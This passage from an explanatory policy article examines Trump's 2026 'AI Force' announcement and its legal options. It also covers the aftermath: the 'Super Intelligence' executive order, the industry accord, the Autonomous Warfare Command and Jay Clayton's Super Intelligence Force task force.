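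Trump could rename the Super Intelligence Office the "AI Force" in much the same way. Its staff could use the title at once, but their powers and budget would stay the same.

### The options compared

| Instrument | Legal basis | Money | Lifespan | What it could do as the "AI Force" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combatant command | Title 10, section 161 | Existing defence accounts | Until a president closes it | Direct the military use of AI, with troops from the services |
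| Defense Department agency | The secretary's general authority and Title 10, section 191 | Existing defence accounts, within the limits on transfers | Until a secretary closes or merges it | Buy, build and test AI tools for the services |
| White House office or czar | The president's executive power and Title 3 | White House funds and borrowed staff; a separate agency needs Congress's support after a year | Often no longer than the president's term | Advise the president and coordinate agencies, but not sue companies or command troops |
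| Civilian hiring programme | Civil service law, including Schedule A | Salaries from the agencies that hire | While agencies keep hiring; members usually stay one or two years | Place AI specialists in agencies, with those agencies' powers |
| Presidential memorandum | The president's constitutional powers and existing laws | Agencies' existing appropriations | Until a president replaces it | Give existing agencies shared tasks and deadlines under one name |

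## What followed the announcement, September to December 2026

In the eleven weeks after Trump's post, his administration adopted a new official term for AI, announced a military command for drones and robots, and set up an AI task force under the director of national intelligence. None was called the AI Force, although the task force was probably the same idea under a new name. The table lists the main events and their legal effect.

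| Date in 2026 | Event | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September | Trump writes that he is forming the AI Force | None |
| 29 September | Trump signs an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" | Binds federal agencies' choice of words, but amends no statute |
| 29 September | The White House presents a voluntary accord with AI companies | Creates no agency or legal duty to join |
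| 30 September | Hegseth announces Autonomous Warfare Command | None until the president establishes the command |
| 4 October | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | Gives existing officials a shared task, but no new powers |
| 13 November | The Department of Defense renames its main AI office | Changes the office's name, but not its programmes or contracts |

### Two weeks without an explanation

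Two days after the post, the White House had still not said whether Trump meant a new armed service, a regulator or some other body, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The White House will not say what Trump’s AI Force is*, an article for the technology site The Next Web. She found no bill, executive order, budget or designated agency behind the announcement. A day later, Graham also reported that Trump had given few details about the force's mission or authority.

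One explanation is that the post was a political message and nobody had yet planned an organisation. Stanciuc quoted Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, as saying that Trump "feels pressure to say something". AI had become a difficult subject for Republicans. Polls by the New York Times and Siena found that 61 per cent of people, and 47 per cent of Republicans, opposed AI data centres. Trump's pollster, Tony Fabrizio, called full support for them a losing position. The day before the post, the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill on what data centres cost the electricity grid.

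Curi similarly reported, citing sources around the administration, that Trump wanted to shift the argument about AI from safety to the economy and to portray people who favoured a slowdown as "doomers". Her sources expected the new czar to be an experienced spokesman with ties to Silicon Valley who could lead an effort to rebrand AI. That role would not require troops or an act of Congress.

Officials and executives were already competing for it. Curi named five people to watch:

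- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management and a former employee of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz
- Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI who had also worked at the firm
- Chamath Palihapitiya, an investor who presents a podcast with David Sacks
- Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer

Sacks was unlikely to return, according to people close to him. He had been a special government employee, a temporary status limited to 130 days of service a year, and left in March when he reached that limit. Such employees may not take part "personally and substantially" in government matters that affect their finances. Curi thought this could push Trump towards someone already in government, and that the need to sell shares could rule out anyone from Anthropic or OpenAI, since both were preparing to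 go public.

### The order on "super intelligence" and the industry accord

Over the weekend of the announcement, Trump asked his Truth Social followers to vote on a new name for artificial intelligence, suggesting "Superior", "Extreme" and "Supreme" Intelligence. On 29 September he signed an executive order that adopted "Super Intelligence" instead. The order, published by the White House as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), was the first formal document to follow the announcement.

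Compton (2026) reports for Fox Business, in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, that the order tells federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official communications. Mills (2026), in *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"*, identifies it as order 14434 and says it covers documents other than statutes. The lawyer Jennifer Dickey noted in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions of "artificial intelligence" stayed unchanged for the time being.

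*Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term. The deadline fell on 28 November. Any draft would become a statutory definition only if Congress enacted it.

The order was a legal act, unlike the post of 19 September, because a president can tell agencies which words to use. Its main effect on the AI Force was to make the name obsolete ten days after Trump introduced it. Any federal AI body he announced after that would probably have "Super Intelligence" in its title.

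Trump signed the order on the day of a White House summit with technology executives. He said the executives had signed a separate voluntary accord, which Fortune said would effectively let the industry police itself. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

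The accord reduced the need for the kind of AI Force that Trump had described. On 19 September he wanted the government to look for bad behaviour in the industry, but ten days later he was relying on the companies to do part of that work themselves. A company would not break the law just by leaving a voluntary accord. If it broke specific promises it had made to the public, the Federal Trade Commission might be able to treat those promises as deceptive, but it would not need an AI Force to do so.

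### Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command (AUTOWARCOM) on 30 September in a speech at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia. Peniston's *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (2026) reported that it would be the military's twelfth combatant command and the first new one since Trump re-established Space Command. A four-star officer would lead it, according to TechSpot's *Pentagon unveils AutoWarCom, a new four-star command* (2026).

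#### A command with a service's work

Combatant commands normally direct operations with equipment the services have bought. AUTOWARCOM's main job would be closer to supplying equipment. A Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Pentagon Creates 'Autowarcom' to Expand AI and Drone Capabilities* (2026) described it as dedicated to "building and providing" autonomous and robotic systems for the whole military. Oliverio (2026) wrote in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* that the command was meant to deal with a purchasing system too slow for the technology.

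This helps explain why the plan included "service-like authorities" for the command. Special Operations Command already has similar powers. With them, a drone command could choose and buy an aircraft itself instead of having to persuade the Army or the Air Force to buy it.

Even with such powers, AUTOWARCOM would not be a service. Hegseth said each service would set up a component command for it (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). A component command is the headquarters through which a service provides its people to a combatant commander. A soldier who flew drones for AUTOWARCOM would still belong to the Army and depend on it for promotion.

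#### Older than Trump's post

The command was not a response to the post. US Southern Command, which covers Central and South America and the Caribbean, had a unit for autonomous warfare by April 2026. Hegseth testified to Congress on the subject that month, and a legislative proposal also came before the post. The eleven days between Trump's announcement and Hegseth's would also have left little time to plan a new four-star command.

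The command also had a different purpose. Hegseth spoke of spreading "autonomous and robotic capabilities across the Joint Force", meaning all the services. Trump had written about the growth of the AI industry and misconduct by companies in it. The two plans are easy to confuse because military drones increasingly use AI, and because some headlines about the command used the term "super intelligence", which came from the order Trump had signed the day before.

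#### What Congress would have to approve

The Pentagon intended to launch the command by October 2027 but needed approval from Congress, according to *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’ To Leverage ‘Super Intelligence’* (Weeks, 2026), an article for the anti-war site Antiwar.com. *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon* (Trevithick, 2026) also gave late 2027 as the starting date.

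Weeks is only partly right about Congress. The president can establish a combatant command without a new law, as he did with Space Command, so AUTOWARCOM does not need a vote in Congress to exist. The law gives that decision to the president, so Hegseth's speech did not establish the command. Congress would still have to fund it, the Senate would have to confirm its four-star commander, and some of its service-like powers would probably need a statute.

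The most immediate problem was funding, which relied on a reconciliation bill that seemed doubtful to pass. The department could probably pay for a small headquarters from its existing accounts, but buying drones for the whole military would cost far more. A command set up to buy them would have little to do if the money did not arrive.

Even if the reconciliation bill passed, Congress would probably have to grant the command's special powers in an annual defence bill (NDAA), because Senate rules keep most non-budgetary provisions out of reconciliation bills. The planned launch date is the start of fiscal year 2028, so the department has one more NDAA in which to ask for those powers.

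### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on Truth Social and put Jay Clayton in charge of it. Clayton had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, before the Senate confirmed him as director of national intelligence in July. Riley called him the administration's second AI czar, after Sacks, and Duster (2026) also called him an AI czar in *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*.

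Curi correctly predicted an insider with another role in the administration, but Clayton was not among the five people she had named. Two of the five, Kupor and Michael, became vice chairs, along with Federal Trade Commission Chairman Andrew Ferguson. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members, and Riley adds Hegseth. Sacks and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice agreed to advise from outside the government.

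Clayton shared Trump's opposition to slowing AI development. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" and rejected a coordinated slowdown in a CNBC interview a few days before his appointment. His powers as director of national intelligence cover the intelligence agencies, so he can ask them, for example, what China is doing with AI. Leading the task force does not let him prosecute an American company.

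#### What the task force has to do

Clayton said the task force would report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by around 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement. Riley reported that the task force would also examine how the government handles the disclosure of security breaches and recommend how agencies could respond better using their existing powers.

Under its charter, the task force must plan how the country would deal with "SI-enabled threats". It is also supposed to prevent "overregulation" and guard against regulatory capture, in which companies gain influence over the officials who regulate them. Trump said the group would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, companies that run critical infrastructure and the AI industry.

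This is the work of a coordinating committee, though its members can carry out some of its recommendations through their own agencies. Ferguson's commission can investigate a company, and Kupor's office can change how agencies hire AI specialists. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) placed the announcement in the context of Trump's meeting with AI executives the previous week, which produced the industry accord.

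#### Whether it is the AI Force

The evidence that the Super Intelligence Force is the AI Force is strong but circumstantial. Trump promised a "Force" and a czar in one post, and fifteen days later he announced a "Force" under a man the press immediately called the czar. In between, he ordered the government to stop using the word "AI". The charter also resembles the September post. Trump wanted to find bad behaviour through the existing justice system without hindering the industry, and the task force is supposed to plan for threats using agencies' existing powers without overregulating.

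The main discrepancy is Trump's comparison with the Space Force, since the task force has no uniformed members of its own and no career system, and its leaders all have other jobs. Fortune's account of the announcement attributes the name to Trump's attempt to rebrand AI and does not mention the AI Force. Trump may still have wanted a larger body and seen the task force as a first step. But the simpler explanation is that he meant "much like I did Space Force" as a boast about founding things, and that Clayton's task force is what he founded.

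The name "SI Force" was still in use at the beginning of December. RealClearPolitics' *White House's New SI Force Should Be Used To Win* (2026) introduces a commentary by Frances Townsend, a former homeland security adviser to President George W. Bush. She thought the force had a chance to strengthen national security.

### Congress and the November elections

No bill to create an AI Force appears to have followed the post. The House had passed its version of the NDAA for fiscal year 2027 in July, two months before Trump mentioned the idea, and the Senate committee's version also predates the post. Neither version sets an end strength for an AI service. The Senate Appropriations Committee wrote its draft defence spending bill in November, after the announcement, but the draft includes personnel accounts only for the existing services.

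Congress had little to act on. In 2019 the administration had sent it a complete draft of the Space Force law with a budget request. If the AI Force had become Clayton's task force, it did not need a law, so the administration had no reason to send a similar draft.

The Congress elected on 3 November meets on 3 January 2027, and bills that the old one has not passed by then lapse. A member who introduced an AI Force bill on 6 December would have had four weeks to get it through both chambers, during a session already occupied with the annual defence and spending bills. In practice, anyone who still wanted a military service would have to start in the new Congress and aim for the NDAA for fiscal year 2028.

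A proposal for a new service can survive an election loss, as the Space Force did. Democrats won the House in November 2018, before the administration had sent Congress its Space Force bill, and Trump signed the law thirteen months later. The Space Force had supporters in both parties who had been working on it since 2017. An AI service had no comparable group behind it, and the members of Congress most interested in new services were already committed to a Cyber Force.

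### The pace compared with 2018

By 6 December 2026, 78 days had passed since Trump's post. By 4 September 2018, the same number of days after he ordered the Department of Defense to start work on the Space Force, the department's plan had been public for almost four weeks.

The comparison is a little unfair to the AI Force, because Congress had ordered the 2018 report before Trump gave his order. It also depends on the starting date. Trump first mentioned a Space Force in his speech at Miramar on 13 March 2018, and 78 days later he had still only talked about it. He gave his order 19 days after that. The AI Force was therefore not yet behind the Space Force's pace if the September post is compared with the Miramar speech, although at Miramar Trump described an idea he was considering, and in September 2026 he wrote that he was already forming the new body.

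Considered as a civilian body, the AI Force took shape much faster than the Space Force. Fifteen days after the post, the Super Intelligence Force had a leader, three vice chairs and a deadline for its first report. The Space Force did not have a chief until 550 days after Trump's order, because Congress first had to create the job. AUTOWARCOM falls between the two, since the Pentagon allowed about a year for it, with much of the money still to be found. Space Command began work eight months after Trump signed the memorandum establishing it.
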